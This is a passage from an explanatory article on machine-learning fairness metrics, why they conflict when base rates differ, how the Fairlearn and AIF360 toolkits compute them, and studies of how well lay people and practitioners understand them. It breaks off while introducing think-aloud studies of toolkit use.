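# How machine-learning developers understand and use fairness metrics

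## What the common fairness metrics measure and why they conflict

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a place on a care programme or bail. These models learn from past cases which features are associated with an outcome, then predict that outcome for new people. A model can be accurate on average and still serve some groups much worse than others. A fairness metric is a formula that turns the model's outputs for different groups or individuals into a number that should show whether the model treats them unequally. The characteristic that separates the groups, such as sex, race or age, is called the sensitive attribute.

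*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once. Computer scientists took up the same problem in the 2010s, and in 2016 it became the subject of a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Free software now computes the formulas in a line or two of code. Practitioners, the people who build, evaluate or manage machine-learning systems at work, must choose which formulas to compute, and the choice depends on what each formula counts.

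### Four counts and five rates

Suppose a company uses a model to choose applicants for interview. Groups A and B each send 100 applicants, of whom 60 in A and 30 in B are truly qualified. The model selects some applicants and rejects the rest, so there are four possible outcomes, which make up the confusion matrix: qualified and selected, qualified and rejected, unqualified and selected, and unqualified and rejected.

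| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives, TP) | 48 | 24 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 12 | 6 |
| Unqualified but selected (false positives, FP) | 8 | 14 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 32 | 56 |

Most group fairness metrics compare rates built from these counts.

| Rate | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
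| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / everyone | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.857 | 0.632 |

The true positive rate and the positive predictive value have the same numerator, the 48 qualified people whom the model selects from A. The true positive rate divides this number by the 60 qualified applicants, and the positive predictive value divides it by the 56 selected applicants. The word "positive" can also mislead. In hiring, a positive decision is good for the applicant, but in criminal justice the positive prediction is usually that a defendant will reoffend, so a false positive harms the defendant.

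### What each metric requires

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(selected | A) = P(selected | B)

The model fails demographic parity because its selection rates for the two groups are 0.56 and 0.38. Practitioners also express this comparison as an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 0.38 / 0.56, or 0.68, which is below the 0.8 that a US employment guideline uses as a warning threshold.

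Demographic parity can be measured without knowing who is qualified. This is a large practical advantage because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) give this as a reason the metric is widely used. As an example, they cite the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose framework for assessing indirect discrimination uses an equivalent measure when an organisation selects people for closer investigation by profiling.

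*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes the standard objections to demographic parity. A company can satisfy the metric by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each group. The metric also rules out even a flawless model. If the company's model made no mistakes, it would select 60 people from A and 30 from B, which would violate demographic parity by more than the current model does.

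Whether that last point counts against the metric depends on how much one trusts the figures 60 and 30. *Common fairness metrics*, a chapter in the user guide for the open-source library Fairlearn, explains that equal selection rates make sense when the data misrepresent the world, or when they represent it correctly but the world is unjust. If "qualified" means "rated highly by past managers", and those managers favoured group A, the gap in base rates partly reflects their favouritism, and there is no reason to preserve a perfect prediction of their ratings.

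Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives, both of which look at qualified and unqualified people separately. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B)

Equalised odds adds a second condition, equal false positive rates:

P(selected | unqualified, A) = P(selected | unqualified, B)

The model satisfies both conditions because a qualified applicant has an 80% chance of selection and an unqualified one a 20% chance, whichever group they come from. A flawless model would also satisfy them, which was part of the attraction for Hardt and colleagues, because it means the goals of better prediction and this kind of fairness are aligned. However, both conditions depend heavily on the label. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a city that predicts crime from arrest records.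 Where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a person with a clean record may simply not have been caught, and equal true positive rates on such data leave the original unfairness in place.

Predictive parity turns the condition around. It requires that the same share of the selected people be qualified in each group:

P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B)

The model fails on this metric because 86% of the people it selects from group A are qualified, compared with 63% from group B. An interviewer who met both sets would have some reason to trust the model's recommendations less for group B, and might start to discount them. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) makes this argument for a closely related condition on scores. If the same score means different things in different groups, whoever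 uses it has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

### Why the metrics conflict

Suppose the company closes the gap in selection rates by keeping its 56 selections from A and choosing 56 people from B at random. This satisfies demographic parity, but a random draw is equally likely to pick qualified and unqualified applicants. On average, it selects 56% of B's qualified applicants, about 17 of the 30, compared with 80% in A. Hardt and colleagues note that something similar can happen unintentionally when a model has little training data on one group and so can barely tell its members apart.

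The table compares the lottery with other ways of selecting from B, with group A as the standard.

| Who is selected | Selection rate | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: 48 qualified, 8 unqualified | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.857 |
| Group B, original model: 24 qualified, 14 unqualified | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.632 |
| Group B, lottery: about 17 qualified, 39 unqualified | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.300 |
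| Group B: 24 qualified, 32 unqualified | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.457 | 0.429 |
| Group B: 24 qualified, 4 unqualified | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.057 | 0.857 |

No choice for B matches A in every column, but some pairs of metrics are compatible. Selecting 24 qualified and 32 unqualified people from B satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity, because equal opportunity doesn't limit false positives. Selecting 24 qualified and only 4 unqualified people satisfies both equal opportunity and predictive parity. Equalised odds, however, conflicts with both demographic parity and predictive parity.

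For demographic parity, write the selection rate as the sum of its two sources, the qualified and the unqualified people whom the model selects:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If equalised odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups and only p differs. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

gap = (p of A − p of B) × (TPR − FPR)

In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the difference between 0.56 and 0.38. The gap closes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which means that the model selects unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones. Bargh and colleagues prove this result and illustrate it with an invented bank, where a third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply for a mortgage would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. One classifier in their example satisfies both equalised odds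 and demographic parity by passing 30% of the applicants who would repay and 30% of those who would not.

The conflict with predictive parity follows from a formula that Chouldechova (2017) gives in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. In a group of n people the true positives number TPR × p × n and the false positives FPR × (1 − p) × n. PPV is the true positives' share of the two together, so the ratio of false to true positives must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions for that ratio equal and solving for FPR gives

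FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The formula gives the expected false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups: 60/40 × 8/48 × 0.8 for group A and 30/70 × 14/24 × 0.8 for group B. If both groups must have the same PPV and the same TPR, the only term on the right that differs is p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 in A and 0.43 in B, so the false positive rates must differ. The last row of the table shows this case. To raise B's PPV to 0.857 without lowering its TPR, the model must make errors on only 5.7% of B's unqualified applicants, while it makes them on 20% of A's.

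There are two exceptions. If the base rates are equal, p/(1 − p) is the same in both groups and the metrics can agree. If prediction is perfect, PPV is 1, the middle factor is zero, and the base rates drop out. For a yes-or-no decision, slightly less than perfect prediction is enough to satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity. A model that selected only 48 qualified people from A and 24 from B would do so while missing a fifth of the qualified applicants in each group. However, predictive parity covers only the people selected. Among those rejected, 23% would be qualified in A and 8% in B.

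The formula helps explain the dispute over the COMPAS risk score. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that it satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found both statements correct. In these records, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and TPR are equal for both groups, the formula gives a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants because of these base rates alone. No adjustment of the cut-off could have satisfied both parties. This does not settle which party chose the right test, and Chouldechova warns that fairness is a social and ethical concept that statistics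 alone cannot define.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for risk scores, where the model gives each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 turn out positive. People who turn out positive must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who turn out negative. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so replacing the model with a panel of human experts would not avoid the conflict.

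Smola and Smola strengthen this result. They consider the score versions of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, which they call independence, separation and sufficiency, and show that when base rates are unequal, no useful but imperfect score fully satisfies any two of them. They also prove that no finite checklist of metrics can certify a model as fair, because if the two groups' data differ at all, some further comparison will show a gap. Their definition of a criterion is broad enough to include comparisons that nobody would call a moral requirement, so the theorem does not show which of the remaining gaps matter.

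The conflicts described so far assume that metrics must be exactly equal across groups, but a company might accept near-equality. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even approximate versions of their three conditions can hold together only when the data are close to one of the two exceptions. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reviews experiments on 18 real-world datasets in which researchers allowed small gaps between groups and found many models that were roughly fair by several supposedly incompatible metrics. These findings are compatible because the severity of the conflict depends on the size of the base-rate gap. If the example's TPR stays at 0.8 and its FPR at 0.2, but the base rates are 0.50 and 0.45, the selection rates differ by 0.03 and the positive predictive values by 0.034. The model would then pass every test with a tolerance of 0.05. With base rates of 0.60 and 0.30, it would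 fail the tests for selection rate and positive predictive value by a wide margin.

### Individuals, and models that cannot see the group

A group average can hide a lot about the people in it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) therefore proposed individual fairness, which requires a model to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand, by a measure of similarity that is public and open to debate. Kusner and colleagues introduced counterfactual fairness, which holds if the decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The four counts are not enough to check either definition. Individual fairness also needs the measure of similarity, and Dwork and colleagues say that obtaining one is among the hardest parts of their proposal. Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model of how the sensitive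 attribute affects everything else in the data, which Kusner and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

Some developers take a much simpler approach, called fairness through unawareness, and delete the sensitive attribute from the model's inputs. This fails when other features carry the same information, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encodings. For example, a model that never receives an applicant's race may still receive an address, a school and a first name that together predict it closely.

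Deleting the attribute can even create unfairness where there was none. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, for reasons unrelated to their driving, and have no more accidents than anyone else. The insurer can observe the colour of the car but not aggression. Suppose aggression adds one point to a driver's taste for red, and membership of the group adds another. A calm driver from the group and an aggressive driver from outside it then both score one point. An insurer that ignores race cannot tell them apart, so it charges them the same and overcharges the calm driver. An insurer that includes race can subtract the point that race explains, leaving only the effect of aggression. Under the paper's linear assumptions, an ordinary regression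 that includes race does this subtraction, and its prices are counterfactually fair.

This example is constructed, and including the attribute could do harm under other causal relations. If no remaining feature is connected with group membership, deleting the attribute removes its influence. But deletion never guarantees that the model will satisfy any of the group metrics. The hiring model in the example could have had no access to group membership and still produced selection rates of 0.56 and 0.38. Calculating those rates requires group labels, so a company that deletes the labels from its records entirely can't check for the difference.

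### What a fairness toolkit does

A fairness toolkit is a software library that computes fairness metrics and offers methods to reduce the disparities they reveal. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) is one of the best known. The paper *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a way to bring research algorithms into industrial use. The toolkit contains metrics for datasets and for models, explanations of the metrics, and mitigation algorithms. Fairlearn began as a Microsoft project in 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021.

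Weerts, Dudík and colleagues explain in *Fairlearn* (2023) that the core of Fairlearn is disaggregated evaluation, or reporting a model's performance separately for each group. The user supplies the true outcomes, the model's predictions, the sensitive attribute and one or more performance measures, and gets back a table with a row for each group. Other functions reduce the table to one number. The demographic parity difference is the highest selection rate minus the lowest. The equalised odds difference is the larger of the between-group gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. For the hiring model, Fairlearn would return a demographic parity difference of 0.18 and an equalised odds difference of 0. If the company switched to the lottery for group B, these would become 0 and 0.36. A developer who looked only at the demographic parity difference would conclude that the lottery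 was an improvement.

The mitigation methods work at three stages. Some alter the data before training, for instance by removing correlations between the other features and the sensitive attribute. Others add a fairness constraint to the training. A third kind leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate cut-off for each group, an approach devised by Hardt and colleagues. In each case, the user sets the fairness target. Weerts and colleagues write that no tool can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee fairness, and that practitioners have to make the trade-offs that suit their own case, which may include not deploying the system. IBM recommends AIF360 only for allocation or risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes, according to *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022).

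The user therefore has to choose both the metric and the groups. The Fairlearn guide gives the example of the University of California, Berkeley, where the graduate school admitted men at a higher overall rate than women in 1973. Only four of its 85 departments showed a bias against women, and six showed a bias against men. Women had tended to apply to more competitive departments. Finer divisions also make the groups smaller, so a few people can determine the result. One of the guide's code examples has 18 records in three groups and yields an equalised odds difference of 1.0, the largest possible value. That value depends on just three people, because the model rejected the only negative case in one group and selected both negative cases in another.

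*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the usual routine as picking a metric, computing it once on a test set and comparing the result with a fixed threshold. Ferrara argues that for small groups the result is often noise. Even with 100 people in each group, the hiring example's gap of 0.18 has a margin of error of about ±0.14. If each group had only ten people, and the model selected six from A and four from B, the gap would be 0.2 and the margin about ±0.43. Fairlearn's function returns the gap but not the margin of error, and the user has to decide whether the gap is too large.

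## How understanding of a metric is tested

Studies of whether people understand fairness metrics use the word "understanding" for at least four things. Comprehension is how well a person answers questions about what a metric requires and implies. Confidence is how well they believe they understand it. Agreement means that they think the metric captures what is fair. Correct use means getting the right result on a task that involves the metric, such as finding the group that a model serves worst.

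A person can have one of these without another, as four imaginary employees of the company in the hiring example show. Ana can explain that demographic parity compares the selection rates of 0.56 and 0.38. She thinks it is the wrong standard for hiring because she can work out that even a flawless model would violate it, so she has comprehension without agreement. Ben is sure he understands demographic parity, and he approves of it because he believes it gives equally qualified applicants the same chance. He has confused it with another metric, so he has confidence and a kind of agreement but no comprehension. Chloe runs Fairlearn, sees that group B has the lowest number in the table and correctly reports that the model selects fewer people from B, but she doesn't know whether the number is a share of all applicants or only of the qualified ones. Dev knows, but he looks up the definition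 every time because he doesn't trust his memory.

These differences matter when explaining a developer's choice. If Ana refuses to use demographic parity, a manager might assume that she has misunderstood it and send her on a course. The course would not change her mind, though it might well change Ben's.

### Developers' own accounts

A search found no tests of how well data scientists, engineers or computing students understand fairness metrics. The search barely covered assessments in university courses, so such tests may exist. Most evidence about practitioners comes from interviews and surveys, which record what people say about their understanding.

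Boufaied and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries and found noticeable gaps in their knowledge. A minority confused fairness with accuracy or were unclear about metrics. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), based on interviews with 22 practitioners, describes fairness definitions as hard for practitioners to interpret and apply. Interviews like these can reveal a misunderstanding but can't establish how common it is, because the interviewer doesn't ask everyone the same questions with known right answers.

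Surveys can record people's opinions about understanding instead of testing it. *From Awareness to Action* (2026), a survey about machine learning in public health, asks respondents to define algorithmic fairness in their own words. It also asks how far their group or organisation considers and understands fairness, on a scale from "not at all" to "fully". The second question combines attention with understanding, and the answer is one person's opinion of their colleagues, so a group that misunderstands fairness could still rate itself highly.

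Requests for help are a little more informative. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) showed data scientists and loan officers designs for an interface for investigating the fairness of loan decisions. Both groups, and the data scientists in particular, wanted to know more about how the metrics were calculated, which ones to select and how to apply them. This suggests that people who can build a model don't necessarily know what its fairness metrics mean. However, some of the requests came from distrust of the metrics, so they don't necessarily show a lack of understanding.

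*Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017) surveyed undergraduates in computer science classes about their views before and after a lecture and discussion. Afterwards, they were more likely to favour algorithms over human judges and to favour transparency. On some questions where they had largely agreed before the class, they agreed less after it. These changes in agreement don't show whether the students' understanding improved, because a student who had just grasped an objection to a metric and one who had been confused by the lecture could both move from "agree" to "unsure".

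### A test of the general public

The largest comprehension tests of fairness metrics were given to people outside machine learning. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha and colleagues (2020) tested whether lay people understand three common definitions: demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. Their online survey presented a definition as a rule a decision-maker had to follow, then asked what the rule required.

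The first study had 147 participants and used demographic parity. Of these, 57 read about the rule applied to hiring, 49 to awards for employees and 41 to awards for art projects. Participants answered an average of 6.2 out of nine comprehension questions correctly.

Before interpreting that average, one needs to know whether the nine questions measure a single thing. Saha and colleagues checked this with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well the items in a test hang together:

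α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the items / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of questions. α is 0 if the answers to different questions are unrelated, because the variance of the total score then equals the sum of the variances for each question. If people who get one question right also tend to get the others right, the total scores are more spread out and α rises towards 1. The first study's α was 0.71, just above the 0.7 that researchers often treat as adequate. For nine questions of similar difficulty, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.21 between any two of them.

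A high α supports adding the nine answers into one score, but it doesn't show what that score measures. Nine word problems about fractions would probably have a high α too, and someone who is good at fractions has an advantage on any test about selection rates. The claim that the score measures comprehension of demographic parity therefore has to rest on the content of the questions.

In the second study, Saha and colleagues randomly assigned 349 people to demographic parity, equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates or equalised odds, which combines the two error-rate conditions. Because assignment was random, score differences larger than chance would produce are due to the rule or its wording, not to differences between the people who read it. Cronbach's alpha was only 0.38 at first. On a nine-question test, that would mean an average correlation between questions of about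 0.06, so the questions had little in common. Saha and colleagues then dropped some of them. Removing the worst-fitting questions is normal practice, but it raises alpha almost by design and leaves a test that covers less of what a rule implies. This makes the second study's scores less trustworthy than the first's.

Saha and colleagues use regression to compare each rule with demographic parity, and don't give an average score for each rule in the text. The version about false negatives was the hardest to understand. A false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the model rejects. It equals 1 minus the true positive rate, so requiring equal false negative rates is the same as requiring equal opportunity. In the hiring example, this rate is 20% in both groups.

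The rule may be difficult partly because it takes several steps to apply. For each group, the reader has to set aside the unqualified applicants, count the qualified ones who were rejected and divide by the number of qualified applicants, then compare the two results. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, however, because equalised odds includes the same condition on false negatives and adds another, yet it wasn't the hardest rule. The negative wording may matter more, since the rule describes fairness as an equal rate of wrongful rejection. If so, people might do better with the same rule phrased as "qualified applicants in both groups must have the same chance of selection".

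People with more education scored higher. They may be better at grasping a fairness rule, or just better at reading a dense paragraph and working with proportions. Developers are mostly well educated and comfortable with proportions, so under either explanation they should do better than the public on this test. But if the second explanation is right, it remains unclear how they would do on questions that require judgement about a metric's consequences. Participants' ratings of their own machine-learning expertise were unrelated to their scores. This is weak evidence about real experts, because a sample of the public contains few of them and self-ratings measure confidence.

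### Answering a different question

About half of the participants in the second study based their answers at least partly on their own ideas of fairness, instead of applying only the rule they had been given. This is a serious problem for any test of whether people understand a metric.

Suppose a test asks whether demographic parity allows the company in the hiring example to select exactly the 90 qualified people. The correct answer is no, because the company would select 60% of one group and 30% of the other. A participant who believes that fair hiring means choosing the best candidates may answer yes. They may have misread the rule, or they may have understood it, disliked the result and answered whether the company *should* be allowed to do this. Both would score zero, so the score doesn't distinguish misunderstanding the rule from disagreeing with it.

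It is just as easy to write a question that participants can answer correctly without understanding the rule. If both groups had 50 qualified applicants, selecting all of them would satisfy both demographic parity and the idea that the best should get the job, so a participant who ignored the rule would still get the question right. To measure comprehension, a question must describe a case in which the rule and the most likely rival ideas lead to different answers, and make it clear that the participant should answer according to the rule.

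Researchers can also ask participants whether they followed the rule, but it isn't obvious what to do with those who didn't. Excluding them would remove about half of the second study's sample, and the remaining participants might be unusually willing to accept a rule they are given. Asking participants to restate the rule in their own words helps identify those who understood it but refused to apply it.

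This difficulty affects another of the study's findings, that people with low comprehension scores expressed less negative feelings about the rule. The simplest explanation is that some objections depend on understanding the rule. People can't resent demographic parity for forcing a company to pass over qualified applicants, for example, unless they see that it can. People who didn't understand the rule may also have substituted their own idea of fairness, which left them little to object to. Or low scorers may have paid less attention and given neutral answers throughout. The study can't fully separate these explanations, but each is a problem for surveys that ask which metric people prefer without first checking what they think it means.

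### A test built around a dashboard

In a more recent test, people used metrics as well as answering questions about them. For *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built FairAware, a dashboard that displays the fairness of an algorithm for suggesting job vacancies. They tested it with 35 human-resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers, all recruited online. The HR employees could take part only if they correctly answered at least three of five questions about their field.

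The data described 10,000 invented job candidates. Verheyden and colleagues had built disparities into them, for example by giving women and people over 53 two fewer skills on average, so they knew which biases a user ought to find. The dashboard presents four metrics:

| Name in FairAware | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Group balance (statistical parity) | The difference between a group's rate of vacancy suggestions and the average rate |
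| Impact ratio | A group's suggestion rate divided by that of the most privileged group |
| Consistency | The share of a candidate's most similar fellow candidates who got the same recommendation |
| What-if fairness (counterfactual fairness) | The share of candidates whose recommendation would change if their sensitive attribute were different |

It also converts the four results to a common scale and combines them into an "overall fairness score". Users can change how much each metric counts towards it. The score caused confusion from the start. In interviews during the design work, one person wondered whether 77% meant that 77 people out of 100 were treated fairly.

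Each participant completed a tutorial of about nine minutes and took a comprehension test. They then spent about 17 minutes on three tasks with the dashboard and retook the same test. The median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after them. The improvement was statistically significant across the whole sample (p = 0.041) but came mainly from the job seekers. Since the first test followed the tutorial, the 39.6% score reflects what participants knew after a short explanation rather than before it. No comparison group retook the test without using the dashboard, so some of the small gain may come from seeing the questions again.

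The percentages are a poor measure of how well people understood the four metrics, because only 16% of the marks were for questions directly about the definition of a metric. Another 72% were for questions involving the overall score, such as which set of weights had produced a given result, and the remaining 12% were for reading a diagram of how attributes influence one another. Knowing the metrics helps with some of these other questions, but a person could know exactly what an impact ratio is and still lose most of the marks.

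The questions about the impact ratio are therefore more useful here than the total. One begins "An impact ratio of 0.75 means that the unprivileged group..." and offers four endings, plus "I don't know". The correct ending is that this group gets the vacancy suggested at 75% of the privileged group's rate. For example, if 10% of men get the suggestion, 7.5% of women do. The metric divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, and 7.5 / 10 is 0.75. The wrong endings correspond to natural mistakes. In one, the unprivileged group's rate is 25% of the other group's, as if the ratio measured the shortfall. In another, the unprivileged group has a 75% chance of getting the suggestion, regardless of the privileged group's rate.

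Before the tasks, 40 of the 70 participants chose the right answer to the multiple-choice question. The next question asked them to explain the impact ratio in their own words, and 16 of those 40 scored zero. They did so even though they could still see the previous question and its answers, and would have earned half a mark just for saying that the metric concerned groups. Guessing explains part of the discrepancy. Of the 66 people who picked one of the four endings, 26 were wrong, and if everyone who didn't know had guessed at random, about nine of the 40 right answers would have been lucky. But the written question also produced errors. Of the 30 people who chose a wrong answer or "I don't know", 11 gave an explanation that earned full marks. It seems that either question alone would have misclassified a good number of people.

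| Before the tasks | Full marks for explanation | Half marks | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right answer (40 people) | 18 | 6 | 16 |
| Chose a wrong answer or "I don't know" (30 people) | 11 | 2 | 17 |

Verheyden and colleagues define an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but they contradict this in their discussion, where they write that a high ratio indicates unfairness.

### Confidence and success without comprehension

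After the tasks, participants rated how well they understood the dashboard. These ratings correlated weakly with comprehension scores (ρ = 0.26) and much more strongly with self-reported familiarity with fairness metrics (ρ = 0.51). Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two measures put people in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Participants who were more familiar with graphs also tended to be more confident (ρ = 0.44), while those who found the tasks more mentally demanding tended to be less confident (ρ = −0.43).

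Two HR employees who had done well on the screening questions felt they understood the dashboard but gave superficial explanations. One justified a set of answers by writing "because it is very clear". Others judged themselves much more harshly than their results warranted. Five participants complained that the diagram of influences was hard to read but then interpreted it correctly. Two of the seven who called it the most helpful part of the dashboard misinterpreted it.

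Verheyden and colleagues conclude that experts may be the users most at risk of unwarranted confidence, but their data support a narrower conclusion. Nobody was recruited for technical expertise, so "familiar with fairness metrics" meant familiar by the standards of HR staff and job seekers. Familiarity also had a weak positive correlation with comprehension (ρ = 0.20). The correlation isn't statistically significant, but with a sample of 70 the confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.4, so familiarity could still help somewhat. There is also a problem with one of the confidence questions, which asked people whether they knew how to get insights from the system *even though* they didn't understand exactly how it worked. Someone could agree strongly and still be realistic about their own comprehension.

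The clearest distinction in the study is between understanding a metric and using it correctly. In the first task, participants chose an attribute such as age or gender and named the group that experienced the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when they needed to say "female", and only four of the remaining 14 named a wrong group. Neither comprehension nor confidence predicted who succeeded. Successful participants tended to spend longer on the task and were somewhat younger.

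This is less surprising given that the dashboard's main page shows results for each group on red, orange and green backgrounds, so a user can find the worst one without knowing what any of the numbers mean. That could be enough for someone whose job is to notice a problem and pass it on. It wouldn't be enough to decide whether the impact ratio or consistency is the better measure of the problem, which the colours don't show. Comprehension may still help with the simpler task, because a study with 70 people and a single yes-or-no result for each could have missed a modest effect.

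### Would developers do better?

Neither test included developers as a group, so neither 6.2 out of 9 nor 43% is a sound estimate of what developers know. Much of what makes the questions hard for the public is routine for developers. A data scientist who evaluates classifiers for a living knows what a false negative is and is used to working out the denominator of a fraction. HR employees did no better than job seekers on FairAware's test, but their experience is in hiring, which doesn't involve the same practice with the underlying arithmetic.

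The nearest comparable test of professionals concerns a different kind of tool, software that charts how much each feature, such as age or education, contributes to a model's predictions. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied how data scientists use it. The researchers first observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company working with a dataset on people's incomes that contained planted problems. For instance, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at 38. Four of the 11 noticed that something was wrong. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues the study covered and rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

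Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Each had access to a tutorial, answered four multiple-choice questions about the charts and described in their own words what the axes represented. People who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. But only 1.9% to 5.6%, depending on the type of chart, accurately described the axis that showed the scores. Around half didn't understand it at all, and many of these thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes in the data. Many of the rest only repeated the axis's title.

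The marking was strict, and some people who wrote only "score" may have known more than they wrote. Even so, the study found that many professionals who could pick out a right answer couldn't say what the number meant. FairAware's impact-ratio questions showed the same weakness among the public. Similarly, a developer can see in Fairlearn's output that an equalised odds difference of 0.36 is larger than 0.18 without knowing that this metric is the larger of two separate gaps.

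Among these 197 people, confidence in understanding the charts had a fairly strong correlation with accuracy at reading them (r = 0.49), nearly double the correlation between confidence and comprehension in FairAware. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tests and different questions about confidence, but it counts against the idea that familiarity gives everyone false confidence. More experienced participants also rated the charts' explanations and the model as less reasonable, and were less willing to deploy the model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists who used similar tools, and again found that the experts were more cautious.

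Some professionals also relied on a tool's reputation when they didn't understand its output. One of the 11 whom Kaur and colleagues observed admitted not fully understanding the scores, but reasoned that the tool was popular and must be showing them for a reason. Another thought that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Unlike members of the public answering a survey about a hiring rule, developers who install a well-known fairness toolkit can rely on its reputation, which could make them less likely to check what a metric means, even if they are able to understand it.

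Developers also have opinions about fairness, so they could have the same problem as half of Saha and colleagues' second sample. A developer who thinks that a fair model is an accurate one might answer every question about demographic parity as if it were about accuracy. Boufaied and colleagues found practitioners who confused the two, but it is hard to tell from an interview whether someone has mixed up the definitions or believes that accuracy is what fairness requires.

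A test for developers would have to measure these separately, and one of its questions could use the lottery from the hiring example. Developers would see Fairlearn's demographic parity and equalised odds differences before the lottery (0.18 and 0) and after it (0 and 0.36), along with the original true and false positive rates of 0.80 and 0.20. They would also be told that the selections from group A are unchanged, and would have to say what happened to the qualified applicants in group B. The increase of 0.36 must come from either the true or the false positive rate, and developers would have to work out which from the fact that the company now selects more people from B, at random. It comes from the false positive rate, which rose from 0.20 to 0.56. The true positive rate fell from 0.80 to 0.56, so qualified applicants in B lost nearly a third of their chance of an interview. A second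 question, with no right answer, could ask whether the company should keep the lottery, and a third could ask how sure developers were of their first answer. If a developer answered the first question correctly and still defended the lottery, further explanation of the metric would probably not change their view about fairness.

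## How practitioners choose metrics when given a fairness toolkit

Researchers have to watch practitioners work on a model to see how they choose fairness metrics. A comprehension test can't predict which metric a developer will pick when using a toolkit. The choice may depend as much on an example in the documentation as on knowledge of the definitions.

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier studies that did not ask participants to use a toolkit on a machine-learning task of their own. Richardson and colleagues, in *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), interviewed 20 practitioners about results that the researchers had already produced with toolkits. Lee and Singh, in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021), assessed six toolkits and used interviews and a survey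 to find out where the toolkits did not meet practitioners' needs.

### Two studies built around set tasks

Deng and colleagues used the think-aloud method, in which participants say what they are looking at, what they are trying to do and what confuses them while they work. This lets the researcher hear their reasons at the moment of the decision, before they have had time to revise them. The method's drawbacks are that talking slows people down and a listener may make them more careful than usual.

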